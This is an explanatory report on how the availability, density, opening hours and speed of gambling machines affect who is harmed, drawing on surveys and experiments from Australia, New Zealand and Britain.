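# How constant availability changes who is harmed, from gambling machines to chatbots

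## Availability, gambling harm and who is susceptible

Gambling is common and seriously harms a small share of the people who take part. In *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling*, Tran, Wardle and colleagues (2024) pooled surveys from 68 countries and territories. They estimated that 46.2% of adults had gambled in the past year and that 1.41% had gambled in a way that put them at substantial risk of harm.

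Commercial gambling has grown greatly since the mid-1980s. Abbott (2017), in *The epidemiology and impact of gambling disorder and other gambling-related harm*, attributes the growth partly to its spread into places that had no gambling before, and partly to the internet and mobile phones. People with phones can now gamble at any hour, just as they can use social media or chatbots. Does constant access to compelling products increase harm only among people already at risk, or does it also harm others? Gambling offers the longest record of evidence because researchers have counted the people it harms for decades, while governments widened and narrowed access to it.

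### What availability means

Availability is how easily a person can start using a product. In *The Relationship Between Physical Availability of Gambling and Gambling Behaviour*, Zoglauer, Czernecka and colleagues (2021) divide it into physical, social and cognitive availability. Physical availability covers the number of venues, their distance and their opening hours. Social availability is how normal gambling seems, for example because of advertising or a family that gambles. Cognitive availability is how much a person knows about the product. In *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021) give an example of each: a ban removes a game's physical availability, disapproving friends reduce its social availability, and rules that are hard to follow reduce its cognitive availability. Cost also affects availability, since a small first bet is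 easier to make than a large one.

Phones make physical availability hard to study. Zoglauer and colleagues left internet gambling out of their review partly because it is available everywhere at all times, so there is no distance or opening hours to measure. Once someone has a betting app on their phone, physical availability is close to its maximum, but price, advertising and social acceptance can still change.

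How easy it is to start gambling is separate from how hard it is to stop. A weekly lottery ticket is easy to buy in a grocery store, but the buyer waits days for the draw. A slot machine in a distant casino is hard to reach, but once there, a player can start each spin right after the last, which researchers call continuous play. *Nudging Online Gamblers to Withdraw Money* treats accessibility and event frequency (the number of bets a game allows in a given time) as different contributors to problem gambling. An older model of exposure, which Zoglauer and colleagues describe, similarly separates dose, the quantity of gambling around people, from potency, the strength of the particular type. It also includes duration, such as the number of years that gambling has been legal.

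Phone apps made gambling both easier to start and harder to stop. *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling* (Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues, 2024) notes that people can now play many lotteries continuously through an app and bet on moment after moment within a single match. If harm rises after such a product arrives, we can't tell from the rise alone whether easier starting or harder stopping caused it.

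### Measuring problem gambling

Surveys commonly measure problem gambling with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which has nine questions about losing control of gambling and its bad consequences. In *Exploring the relationship between gambling activities and Problem Gambling Severity Index*, a report by Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, respondents answer each question with "never" (0 points), "sometimes" (1), "most of the time" (2) or "almost always" (3), so totals run from 0 to 27. A total of 1 to 2 means low risk, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling. A person can reach 8 by answering "sometimes" to eight questions, or by answering "almost always" to two and "most of the time" to a third. People who did not gamble in the past year count as 0 in population figures.

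A diagnosis of gambling disorder under the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* requires at least four of nine signs within 12 months, including chasing losses, lying about the extent of one's gambling and repeatedly failing to cut back. The behaviour must also cause clinically significant impairment or distress, and a manic episode must not explain it better. The survey category of problem gambling overlaps heavily with the diagnosis. *Incidence and predictors of problem gambling in first-episode psychosis* cites correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 between the two in general population samples. But a score on the Problem Gambling Severity Index involves no clinician's judgement about impairment, so a score of 8 or more is not a diagnosis.

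In the 2025 round of the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, 2.4% of adults scored 8 or more, 3.5% scored 3 to 7 and 7.8% scored 1 to 2. These figures depend heavily on how the survey is done. SBC News (2026), a trade publication, reported that an NHS health survey in England put problem gambling at about 1% for 2024, while the Commission's previous round, using the same index, had put it at 2.7% for Great Britain. The Commission attributes much of the gap between online and in-person surveys to people reporting fewer problems to an interviewer. The choice of questionnaire also matters, and *The effect of the choice of screening test* gives a range of 0.12% to 5.8% for past-year problem gambling across different tests. A rise from one survey to the next is therefore weak evidence that problem gambling has increased, unless both surveys used the same questions, cut-off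 and interview method.

A prevalence figure that counts only people scoring 8 or more may miss most gambling harm. Abbott cites research from the Australian state of Victoria in which problem gamblers accounted for only 15% of all gambling harm. People with lower scores were each less badly affected, but there were far more of them. A policy could therefore substantially reduce harm in that larger group while barely changing the prevalence figure.

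The other is turnover among problem gamblers. Problem gambling rates usually stay about the same over a few years, but Abbott reports that each year roughly half of problem gamblers leave the category and others replace them. Between a third and two-thirds of the replacements are former problem gamblers who have relapsed. A "new case" in a survey is therefore often someone with a long history of trouble, which matters when judging whether availability reaches new people.

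### Who is susceptible

The susceptible minority consists of people whose traits or circumstances make harm from a given exposure more likely. A meta-analysis published in 2021 pooled 104 surveys of general adult populations and ranked 57 possible risk factors. It used a fairly low threshold for problem gambling, a PGSI score of at least 3 or the equivalent on other tests. The table lists some of its odds ratios. The odds of problem gambling are the chance that a person has the problem divided by the chance that they do not. An odds ratio divides the odds for people with a risk factor by the odds for people without it, so a value of 1 means no difference.

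| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internet gambling | 7.59 | 5.24–10.99 |
| Gaming machines outside casinos | 7.20 | 5.82–8.90 |
| Poker | 5.39 | 4.27–6.82 |
| Attempted suicide | 4.92 | 2.15–11.27 |
| Casino table games | 4.91 | 4.34–5.55 |
| Problems due to alcohol or drugs | 4.66 | 3.26–6.65 |
| Anxiety | 3.76 | 2.90–4.86 |
| Family member with a gambling problem | 3.69 | 2.98–4.58 |
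| Depression | 3.29 | 2.73–3.97 |
| Being male | 2.08 | 1.90–2.29 |
| Being under 30 | 1.98 | 1.77–2.21 |
| Income in the bottom third | 1.42 | 1.29–1.57 |
| Weekly lottery | 1.36 | 1.14–1.62 |

In the typical survey, about 3% of people who did not gamble online had gambling problems by this standard. With an odds ratio of 7.59, the share among people who did gamble online would be about 19%.

The largest ratios are for what people play, especially continuous games, and the smallest are mostly for demographic traits such as age, sex and income. Those for mental health and substance problems lie in between. This ranking does not establish that the product matters more than the person, because the surveys recorded gambling habits and gambling problems at the same time and the pooled figures are not adjusted for other differences between people. Someone who already has a gambling problem may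 take up online betting as one more way to gamble. Bankruptcy and depression could likewise be causes of heavy gambling, results of it, or both.

People who play one risky game also tend to gamble in several other ways. *Causal inference methods in gambling research* (James, 2023) finds stronger evidence of harm from slot machines and similar games than from other forms of gambling when researchers control for this wider involvement. But the results vary between studies.

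Even the personal characteristics are hard to interpret. Youth and male sex may partly be proxies for impulsivity. Low income may partly be a proxy for exposure, since a person can look susceptible in a survey because they live near more machines. *Accessibility, neighborhood socioeconomic disadvantage and expenditures on electronic gambling machines* reports that studies in Europe, North America and Oceania consistently find machines easier to reach in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. In the 2025 British survey, 4.5% of adults in the most deprived fifth of areas in England scored 8 or more on the PGSI, compared with 1.2% in the least deprived fifth. That gap could reflect who lives in those areas or how much gambling surrounds them, and most plausibly reflects both.

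### Three accounts of what more availability does

Under the access hypothesis, harm in a population rises and falls with availability. Zoglauer and colleagues state a strict form, in which harm changes in proportion to availability.

Under the adaptation hypothesis, harm rises for a time after a product arrives, then levels off or declines even if availability keeps growing, because the novelty wears off, people learn from others' losses, and treatment and prevention services appear. Harm can also level off because so much gambling is already available. In a town with a machine in every bar, one more may make little difference. Zoglauer and colleagues call this satiation and distinguish it from adaptation, which depends on how long people have lived with gambling.

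Access and adaptation can both affect harm in the same place, with new machines increasing it while experience reduces it. Zoglauer and colleagues found considerable support for each across 27 studies. However, only two of those studies were longitudinal, so the evidence is a poor basis for judging a hypothesis about change over time.

The total consumption model concerns how much people use a product, rather than how available it is. Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow (2023), in *Gambling consumption and harm*, trace it to Sully Ledermann, who argued in 1956 that a population's average drinking predicts how many people drink to excess. Applied to gambling, the argument starts from a distribution in which most people gamble little and a long tail of people gamble a lot. If that shape stays roughly the same across populations, a population with a higher average also has a longer tail, and more people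 exceed any given threshold for heavy gambling. The extended version adds that harm also rises and falls with the average.

The model can hold whether or not moderate gamblers suffer harm, but the best policy response depends on whether they do. A government could concentrate on the heaviest gamblers if risk stays flat until gambling becomes heavy and then climbs steeply, but if risk rises steadily from low levels, much of the harm falls on ordinary customers. Five of the seven studies that Kesaite and colleagues examined found mostly that risk climbed steeply only once gambling became heavy. However, some of the measures in those five studies grouped spending into unequal bands and then treated the bands as equal steps, which can create such a curve artificially. The two studies with better measures found that risk rose in a straight line, or rose early and then flattened, but this is limited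 evidence, and one of the two used a method that may understate harm among the heaviest gamblers.

Heavy spenders are also not necessarily problem gamblers. In a survey by Grönroos and colleagues, which the review covers, the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most accounted for half of all spending, but only 29% of them were problem gamblers.

Kesaite and colleagues argue that the link between average and heavy use should weaken when each person's use is capped. Sweden rationed alcohol individually from 1919 to 1955, which limited the heaviest drinking regardless of how much the population drank in total. They expect strict compulsory limits on individual gambling to work similarly, preventing the heaviest gambling without necessarily reducing total gambling by much.

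All three accounts address how much harm there is, but not who the additional harmed people are. The answer matters politically. Wardle and colleagues accuse the gambling industry of drawing attention away from its own products and conduct by placing responsibility on individuals, particularly those with gambling problems. Kesaite and colleagues argue that a close link between total gambling and the number of problem gamblers is evidence against explaining harm by individual vulnerability alone.

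### A worked example

An invented population illustrates the difference between the two questions. Suppose 10% of people are susceptible. Everyone has a risk score, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 among the susceptible and 0 among the rest. Harm begins above a score of 2, which is one standard deviation above the susceptible group's mean and two above the other group's.

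Now a product becomes easier to reach and scores move up. The table shows the starting point and three possible changes.

| Change in risk scores | Susceptible people harmed | Other people harmed | Harmed overall | Susceptible share of those harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 15.9% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 44% |
| Everyone up by 0.25 | 22.7% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 39% |
| Only the susceptible up by 0.25 | 22.7% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 53% |
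| Susceptible up by 0.5, others by 0.25 | 30.9% | 4.0% | 6.7% | 46% |

Susceptible people each run about seven times the risk of anyone else, but at the starting point they are already a minority of those harmed because other people outnumber them nine to one.

When everyone moves up by 0.25, total harm rises by more than half and susceptible people's share of it drops to 39%. In a town of 10,000, about 68 more susceptible people and about 156 more of the others are harmed, so seven in ten of the additional cases come from outside the susceptible group. Individual risk still rises more for susceptible people, by 6.8 percentage points compared with 1.7 for everyone else.

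When only the susceptible move, total harm still rises, from 3.6% to 4.3%, but now their share of it grows to 53%. Total harm rises in both cases, so no one could tell from the totals alone whether the product had reached new people.

The make-up of the harmed group can also mislead, by suggesting that the problem is confined to susceptible people. In the last row, 156 more people outside the susceptible group are harmed, the same number as when everyone moved equally. The susceptible share still rises from 44% to 46%, but only because harm among the susceptible grew even faster.

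The arithmetic simplifies real populations. Researchers can't directly observe who is susceptible, risk does not follow a neat bell curve, and under adaptation the scores would fall again over time. But the arithmetic does show why one survey, taken after a product has spread, is not enough. Such a survey might find that half of problem gamblers have a history of depression, which would fit any of the changes in the table. To tell these changes apart, researchers need the rate of harm in each group before and after availability changed, and preferably the same rates in a place where availability stayed the same.

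## Numbers and opening hours of gaming machines in Australia and New Zealand

Australia and New Zealand come close to offering that comparison, because gaming machines, which both countries call pokies, arrived in different places at different times, and researchers surveyed the population for gambling problems throughout. New South Wales legalised the machines in 1956. Most other states and territories followed in the 1990s, and by 1997 only Western Australia had kept them out of pubs and clubs (Markham, Young and colleagues, 2017, *A meta-regression analysis of 41 Australian problem gambling prevalence estimates*). New Zealand introduced them in the late 1980s.

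In *Electronic gaming machine accessibility and gambling problems*, Russell, Browne and colleagues (2023) count 192,768 machines in Australia outside Western Australia, in 11 casinos, 2,953 hotels (pubs) and 1,840 clubs. Because pubs and clubs have the machines, most people there live within a few kilometres of one. Spending rose quickly after the machines arrived. In Victoria, annual gambling expenditure per person rose from $400 in 1991 to $1,500 in 2001, adjusted for inflation.

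### Machine density and problem gambling

The main test of the access and adaptation hypotheses in the two countries is Storer, Abbott and Stubbs (2009), *Access or adaptation?* They pooled 34 surveys conducted since 1991, converted the results to a common scale of problem gambling, and found higher rates in places with more machines per person.

The 34 surveys also showed no sign of satiation, the point at which another machine makes little difference. So few surveys are only weak evidence that satiation never happens, but they gave no support to the idea that Australia and New Zealand had already reached it at the machine numbers surveyed.

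Among places with the same density of machines, later surveys found less problem gambling, as the adaptation hypothesis predicts. Density and time therefore both seem to affect problem gambling. It rises when a state adds machines quickly enough to outweigh the decline over time. It falls when the state stops adding them, even though each machine may still do as much harm compared with having no machine there. New Zealand's record fits this pattern. Markham and colleagues cite Abbott's finding that problem gambling there fell over nine years while total gambling losses rose substantially.

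A decline over time may be due to restrictions on gambling rather than people learning to cope with the machines. Abbott's list of possible reasons includes smoking bans in venues, which interrupt play by making smokers go outside, and caps on machine numbers. If such rules caused much of the decline, a government that left the machines alone and relied on adaptation would see a smaller one.

### What the surveys can bear

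Markham and colleagues tested a related claim, that problem gambling rises with the amount a population loses. They matched 41 estimates of problem gambling from Australian states and territories, based on 267,367 adults, to the share of household income lost on machines and in casinos in the same year. The rate of problem gambling was 1.33 times as high for each additional percentage point of household income lost (95% credible interval 1.04 to 1.71).

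In the data, household losses on gaming machines ranged from 0.59% of income in the Australian Capital Territory in 2014–15 to 2.73% in New South Wales in 1999. That gap would predict about 1.8 times as much problem gambling in the place with higher losses, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.1 times. The evidence that problem gambling rises with losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much it rises.

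The surveys are the main source of this uncertainty. Two telephone surveys in Victoria in 1999 used the same test, the South Oaks Gambling Screen, but found problem gambling rates of 0.80% and 2.14%. After Markham and colleagues adjusted for losses, the year and three features of survey method, chance differences in who was sampled explained no more than 14% of the remaining differences, and the rest came from something they had not measured.

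Changes in method can also look like adaptation. In New South Wales the estimated rate fell from 2.55% in 1999 to 0.80% in 2006, while losses barely changed, at 2.73% and 2.57% of household income. But the 1999 survey used the South Oaks Gambling Screen and the 2006 survey used the Problem Gambling Severity Index, and in the pooled data the South Oaks test gave rates about twice as high. Whether Markham and colleagues found a decline over time depended on how they corrected for these differences. Estimates were 4% higher for each year earlier a survey was done when they fixed the corrections in advance from earlier research, but the trend disappeared when they let the data determine the corrections. I would therefore put less weight on adaptation than on access, since the link with losses was similar in all three of their models, although in one the interval just included no link.

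Markham and colleagues found no link between losses and moderate-risk gambling, the category just below problem gambling. This appears to contradict the total consumption model, which predicts that milder gambling problems should also rise with losses. However, they suspect that the measure of moderate-risk gambling is at fault, because none of their statistical models explained even 1% of the variation in moderate-risk rates, and an earlier validation study had found no practical difference between people who scored 1 to 2 on the index and people who scored 3 to 7.

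Zoglauer and colleagues looked beyond these two countries. They weighted the results of the 27 studies they reviewed by quality and found that 66% of the evidence on problem gambling favoured the access hypothesis. That figure overstates the agreement between studies, because their formula counts the number of studies on each side twice. Ten equally good studies that split six to four would score 69% instead of 60%. Only four studies could test adaptation, which requires surveys at three or more points in time, and none properly tested satiation.

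All of these studies compare areas, and companies put machines where they expect people to play them. An area may therefore have many machines because many of its residents already gambled heavily. This is less of a problem when comparing whole states than when comparing suburbs, because state law limits the total number of machines, but states also differ in other ways. A stronger test needs a place where the law, rather than low demand, kept machines away.

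### Western Australia as a natural experiment

Western Australia allows gaming machines only in one casino in Perth, which has 2,466. The state has about a tenth of Australia's adults and roughly one-ninth as many machines per adult as the rest of the country. Other forms of gambling are about as easy to reach there as elsewhere in Australia. Russell and colleagues used a telephone survey of 15,000 adults to compare Western Australia with the rest of the country.

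| Measure | Western Australia | Rest of Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who gambled in the past year | 62.9% | 56.3% |
| Adults who played gaming machines | 8.7% | 17.3% |
| Adults who played casino games | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Average problem gambling score among gamblers (0–27) | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Gamblers scoring 8 or more | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Adults harmed by someone else's gambling | 4.3% | 6.2% |

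Western Australians were more likely to gamble than people elsewhere in Australia, but they had fewer gambling problems. Russell and colleagues estimate that gambling problems in the state were 65.4% of the level elsewhere, and lower machine use accounted for nearly all the difference. People who played machines there were as likely to have problems as equally frequent players in other states. This suggests that the difference came from how many people played and how often, rather than from the slightly slower machines in Perth.

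The comparison also suggests that people prone to gambling problems do not all switch to other games when there are no machines nearby. If they did, Western Australia would have as many problems as everywhere else. Some may have switched, since more people there played casino table games and blamed them for harm, but this made up for only a small part of the difference. Russell and colleagues conclude that the harm has more to do with the machines than with the people who play them. The data support a narrower conclusion, that some people did not have gambling problems but would have had them if machines were nearby, and those people could still have been unusually susceptible.

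Fewer than 4% of the people called for the survey completed an interview. The 0.9% of Western Australian gamblers who scored 8 or more amounts to about five people, so the difference in average scores is more reliable. Western Australia has few machines and they are far from most homes, so it is unclear whether the number or the distance matters more.

Western Australia had almost 90% fewer machines per adult, half as many machine players and a third fewer gambling problems. Harm falls with availability, but by a much smaller proportion, which is useful to know when judging smaller restrictions.

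### Who was harmed

Poorer people are more exposed to gaming machines because the machines are concentrated in poorer districts (see the previous section). However, *Physical accessibility of gaming opportunity and its relationship to gaming involvement* (Vasiliadis, Jackson and colleagues, 2013), a review of 39 studies, described the links between distance to machines, their density and problem gambling as complex.

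Problem gamblers accounted for only 15% of the harm in the Victorian research mentioned earlier. When most harm comes from the large group at lower risk, public health researchers call it the prevention paradox. Whether this holds for gambling depends largely on what counts as harm. In New South Wales in 2024, 3.1% of adults were at moderate risk and 0.9% at high risk, according to figures reported by the trade publication PubTIC.

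Suppose that 40% of the moderate-risk group and 80% of the high-risk group cut back on other spending because of gambling. That is 124 people at moderate risk and 72 at high risk, so the paradox holds. If 1% of the moderate-risk group and 10% of the high-risk group lose their homes, that is about 3 people at moderate risk and 9 at high risk, and the paradox no longer holds. These percentages are invented, but the systematic review *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?* found a similar pattern. Most reported harms came from lower-risk gamblers, while the most severe, such as serious psychological distress, were most common among problem gamblers.

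*The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* describes an objection from Delfabbro and King, who argue that an experience should count as harm only if it meaningfully reduces someone's wellbeing. Otherwise, a long list of minor regrets can make ordinary gamblers look like the main victims. This is a good reason not to add up harms as though they were equal, but the milder harms are still important, since a few hundred dollars matters to a household with little to spare. Policies aimed at the heaviest players can prevent many of the worst outcomes, but will leave much of the milder harm in place.

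### Cutting the number of machines

South Australia reduced the number of its machines by 15%. An evaluation that examined machine revenue and interviewed 400 regular players found only limited evidence that people had changed their behaviour or that spending had fallen significantly. Victoria removed 406 machines from parts of the state. Russell and colleagues note that 5,088 machines, or 93%, remained in those areas, and that spending on machines hardly changed.

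The likely explanation is that venues have more machines than they need. A pub with 30 machines and never more than 20 players at a time can lose five machines without anyone having to wait. Venues would also presumably give up their least popular machines first. Russell and colleagues argue that cuts have to be large enough for demand to exceed supply. Caps have the same limitation. In Victoria, spending kept rising for several years after the state capped machine numbers, because people could use the existing machines more.

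These results are compatible with the link between density and problem gambling. Much of the difference in density between places comes from whether there is a venue nearby, and removing a few machines from every venue leaves the venues as close as before. The link that Storer and colleagues found may therefore describe differences between places better than it predicts the effect of removing some machines from each venue.

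The effect of raising a cap is equally hard to evaluate when other rules change too. The Northern Territory doubled its limit for hotels from 10 machines to 20, raised its limit for clubs from 45 to 55, and allowed machines in these venues to take banknotes. Stevens and Livingstone (2019), in *Evaluating changes in electronic gambling machine policy on user losses*, tracked what players lost between 2005 and 2015. Any rise in losses after these changes could be because there were more machines or because players could put money into them faster.

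New South Wales is slowly reducing its number of gaming machines. According to Inside State Government's *New gaming reforms to cash in on facial recognition*, the state has around 87,000 machines in about 2,100 clubs and hotels. Venues that transfer entitlements to operate machines forfeit one in three, and the government plans to raise this to one in two. South Australia's experience suggests that this will do little to reduce harm until machine rooms close or players have to wait for a machine.

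### Closing machines at night

New South Wales has also limited opening hours. From April 2002, venues had to switch off their machines between 6am and 9am, and in May 2003 the state extended the break to six hours, from 4am to 10am. Unlike a cut in machine numbers, a compulsory break makes everyone in the room stop playing, including people who have been there since the evening.

*Review of Gaming Machine Shutdown Hours Framework* (2024), by the state regulator Liquor & Gaming NSW, cites research in which just under 5% of machine players usually gambled between 2am and 8am. Almost 65% of them were at risk of gambling harm, compared with just over half of those who usually played between midnight and 2am. A night closure therefore mainly affects at-risk players. It reaches few people in the most disadvantaged areas, who made up only 5% of players who usually gambled after midnight, compared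 with 23.6% of daytime players.

Most players go home when the machines are switched off. Among high-risk gamblers, 68% in a 2008 study and 48% in a 2019 study did so or expected to. Those who moved on to another venue were all at-risk or high-risk gamblers. The people a closure is meant to help are therefore the most likely to switch venues, which is a strong argument for closing every venue at the same time.

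For more than 20 years, New South Wales exempted about a fifth of venues from its limits on gaming machine hours because they were in tourist areas, had claimed financial hardship or had traditionally opened early. Some of the hardship claims were doubtful, and three clubs with hardship exemptions were among the ten most profitable in the state for gaming machines. Exempt venues were also more likely than others to be in areas at moderate or high risk of gambling harm.

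The regulator concluded that a six-hour closure starting no later than 4am is effective at minimising harm. The evidence is mostly about who plays at night and what they do, or expect to do, when a room closes. It is good evidence that the closure interrupts play by the people it is meant to protect, but much weaker evidence that it reduces the number of people with gambling problems. Showing that would require comparing rates of gambling problems before and after the closure, or between places with different hours.

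Closing at 4am may also be too late. At venues with exemptions that let them open for some of the closed period, only about 3% of the money was bet between 4am and 10am, compared with about 13% between midnight and 4am, when machines can run under the standard rule. In 2010 the Productivity Commission, an advisory body to the Australian government, accepted research that a three-hour closure does little for high-risk gamblers, and recommended a closure of at least six hours starting no later than 2am. In Queensland, 48% of clubs and hotels with machines must stop gaming earlier, by 12.31am.

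Pubs and clubs in New South Wales must turn off all gaming machines from 4am to 10am every day. This rule has applied to almost every venue since 1 April 2026, when the state ended more than 650 exemptions (NSW Government, *More than 650 gaming machine exemptions revoked to address gambling harm*, 2026). The effect may be smaller than that number suggests, because 392 of the 673 venues with exemptions in the 2024 review already closed their machines for six hours at a different time, such as 2am to 8am. The break at those venues now starts later, and some could run machines between 2am and 4am if their licences allow it.

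The regulator has begun to enforce the rule. *Liquor & Gaming NSW Fines Two Venues After Checking 51 on Pokies* (Tupikova, 2026) reported the first results in October. The hours may still change, because the reform package described in The Drop's *STRONGER PROTECTIONS* includes a review of the mandatory closure. One critic quoted by News Of The Area (2026) wants the government to legislate a longer closure instead.

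## The speed and continuity of slot machine play

A gaming machine allows another bet within seconds of the last result, while roulette players wait for the wheel to stop and the dealer to pay out. A lottery with two weekly draws has an event frequency of two per week, and a machine with a round every five seconds has an event frequency of 12 per minute. Harris and Griffiths (2017), in *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling on Psychological and Behavioural Factors*, put the industry standard for machines at about one round every three seconds. Some online games are faster.

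### How machines remove pauses

Stored credit lets players bet repeatedly without handling money between bets. A player inserts a banknote, and the machine converts it into credits, subtracts each bet and adds each payout. The player can bet winnings immediately, while cashing out takes an extra step. One press of a button repeats the previous bet. Machines used to have levers, and the podcast 99% Invisible attributes their disappearance to an effort to prevent interruptions in play.

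Auto-play starts each round without a button press. *Offering an auto-play feature likely increases total gambling activity at online slot-machines* reports an experiment at a Swedish online casino, where most games with the feature could run 10 to 100 rounds in a row. Swedish law required at least three seconds between rounds, so auto-play made it easier to continue without raising the maximum speed. Total gambling probably still rose, but auto-play also sped up play for people who would have hesitated between presses, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of continuity and speed.

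Many machines let people bet on several lines of symbols at once, which produces what researchers call losses disguised as wins. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets 1 cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a real win.

A near miss is a losing result that looks close to a winning one, such as two matching symbols on the line and the third just above it. Tavares, Martins and colleagues (2003) explain in *Factors at Play in Faster Progression for Female Pathological Gamblers* that such displays encourage another bet without changing the probability of winning. A near miss brings the player no closer to winning than any other loss.

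### One minute of play

Suppose a player bets $1 every three seconds on a machine that returns, on average, 90% of the money bet. The expected loss is the stake times the number of rounds times the share the machine keeps, or $1 × 20 × 0.10 = $2 a minute, which is $120 an hour. The player bets $20 a minute, but most of that is money the machine has already paid back.

The table also estimates the results a player sees, based on the mix from a 20-line game in *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect During Multiline and Single-Line Slot Machine Play*, where 300 rounds contained 197 plain losses, 63 losses disguised as wins and 40 wins.

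| In one minute | 3-second rounds | 6-second rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 20 | 10 |
| Total bet | $20 | $10 |
| Expected loss | $2 | $1 |
| Plain losses | 13 | 7 |
| Losses disguised as wins | 4 | 2 |
| Wins | 3 | 1 |

At the faster speed, about seven results a minute look like wins, but only three are.

Halving the speed halves the expected loss only if the player keeps the same stake and plays for the same time. A player who doubles the stake to $2 is back to losing an average of $2 a minute. Someone who always plays until they have lost $100 will lose it at either speed, in an average of 50 minutes on the faster machine and 100 minutes on the slower one. In British interviews that Harris and Griffiths describe, a regular gambler liked slower, more complicated games because they made money last longer.

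### How quickly machine players develop problems

Critics have called gaming machines the "crack cocaine" of gambling. In *Electronic gaming machines*, Dowling, Smith and Thomas (2005) observed that the comparison had become popular well before researchers began to test it. One test is whether machine players develop problems sooner than people who gamble in slower ways.

In *Rapid Onset of Pathological Gambling in Machine Gamblers*, Breen and Zimmerman (2002) studied 44 patients at a Rhode Island clinic who met the criteria for pathological gambling, now called gambling disorder. The 25 who mainly played machines when they first met the criteria had gone from regular play to pathological gambling in 1.08 years on average, compared with 3.58 years for the 19 who mainly gambled in other ways, such as on cards or horses. Sex, depression and substance problems did not predict the speed of onset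 once Breen and Zimmerman accounted for the type of gambling.

Breen (2004), in *Rapid Onset of Pathological Gambling in Machine Gamblers: A Replication*, found the same pattern in 180 patients at the clinic, among both men and women. Pathological gambling developed faster when the form of gambling was more rapid, continuous and repetitive. In Brazil, Tavares and colleagues measured the time between a sharp increase in gambling and the first problems in 140 patients. It was a year or less for 79% of patients who had only ever played electronic bingo and video lottery terminals (a type of gaming machine), compared with 46% of those who had played older games.

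The figure of 1.08 years depends on when Breen and Zimmerman started counting. If a patient switched games before developing a problem, they counted only from the switch. One man bet regularly on horses and dogs from the age of 22, took up video poker at 38 and met the criteria at 39, which they counted as one year instead of 17. This is a sensible way to measure time on machines, but the machine players as a group were not new to gambling. On average they began gambling regularly at 37.5 and met the criteria at 43.5, six years later. For the other patients the gap was only 3.7 years. Machines may have harmed people who had gambled safely for years, or those years may have made them more likely to develop a problem with whatever they played next.

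The study's timing also biases the results towards machine players developing problems quickly. Rhode Island legalised gaming machines in September 1992, and the clinic assessed these patients by July 2000. Anyone who needed ten years to develop a problem on the state's machines could not yet have been in the sample, while people who bet on cards or horses could have taken decades. Among the 30 patients whose disorder began after legalisation, it took an average of 1.1 years to develop in machine players and 2.3 years in the rest. The second group had only six people, and the difference was not statistically significant.

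All these times rely on patients' memories. When a second interviewer questioned 16 of the Rhode Island patients 6 to 12 months later, they gave nearly the same ages, but they could have repeated the same errors. A patient who blames machines may remember a faster decline than the one that happened, and the start of a problem is harder to date if it began 20 years ago.

These studies also included only people who had developed a disorder, so the results don't show what share of players develop one. Suppose one game harms 1 in 100 players, all within a year, and another harms 10 in 100 over four years. A study of patients would find faster onset with the first game, even though the second harms ten times as many players.

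Patterns among patients may not hold in the general population. Tavares and colleagues found that women progressed to disorder faster than men, even after accounting for the games they played. But *Does Telescoping Exist in Male and Female Gamblers?* describes an Australian study of more than 4,600 twins in which men progressed faster. In Breen and Zimmerman's data, women appeared to progress faster when patients were classified by their current game, but not when they were classified by the game they were playing when the disorder began.

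Finally, the patients chose their own games. People who were already losing control, or who wanted to escape distress, may have preferred machines. Breen and Zimmerman acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the machines from the psychology of the people who choose them, or from the machines' convenience. Ten patients changed games after developing a disorder, and all ten moved to machines, so machines may attract people who already have gambling problems as well as cause such problems. The clinic studies are good evidence that many patients had played machines only briefly before developing a disorder, but weak evidence about the risk to a typical new player.

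### Experiments on speed

Experiments avoid self-selection because researchers set the speed. In a Danish experiment that Harris and Griffiths review, 15 pathological gamblers and 15 people without gambling problems played a commercial slot machine with two-second rounds and a version with three-second rounds. They could stop whenever they liked, and the researchers ended each session after an hour. With two-second rounds, nine of the pathological gamblers and one of the others played for the full hour. With three-second rounds, six of the pathological gamblers and three of the others did.

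The extra second narrowed the gap between the groups, but partly because more people without gambling problems played to the end. The pathological gamblers reported less desire to play the slower version again, but the researchers had also set that version to return 50% of bets instead of 83%. The sessions were too short, though, for this to produce a detectable difference in payouts. The experiment justifies larger tests, but too few people changed their behaviour for it to settle the question.

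Harris and Griffiths found 11 studies of speed, nine of them experiments. Players generally found faster games more exciting, whether or not they had gambling problems, but the results for behaviour were less consistent. In the largest experiment, researchers altered machines in Australian venues and observed 779 gamblers. Slowing the machines from 3.5 to 5 seconds a round had no significant effect on how long people played, how many bets they made or how much they lost. Lowering the maximum bet to $1 reduced all three.

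In a Canadian experiment, problem gamblers reported more trouble stopping than other players when researchers made the game faster and left the sound on, though this design cannot isolate the effect of speed. In a Norwegian experiment, students with some gambling problems placed larger bets than other students when results came 0.4 seconds after the bet, but not when they took 1.7 or 3 seconds.

A much larger slowdown had a clearer effect. In *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2023) gave 1,002 experienced players £4 each and limited one group to one spin a minute. That group gambled less money, because the drop in spins outweighed any increase in bet size. They also spent more time gambling, according to the review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, so the limit would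 not suit someone who wants to gamble for fewer hours. Britain's rule is far milder, requiring at least 2.5 seconds between online slot spins, but the Gambling Commission reports less intense play since it began.

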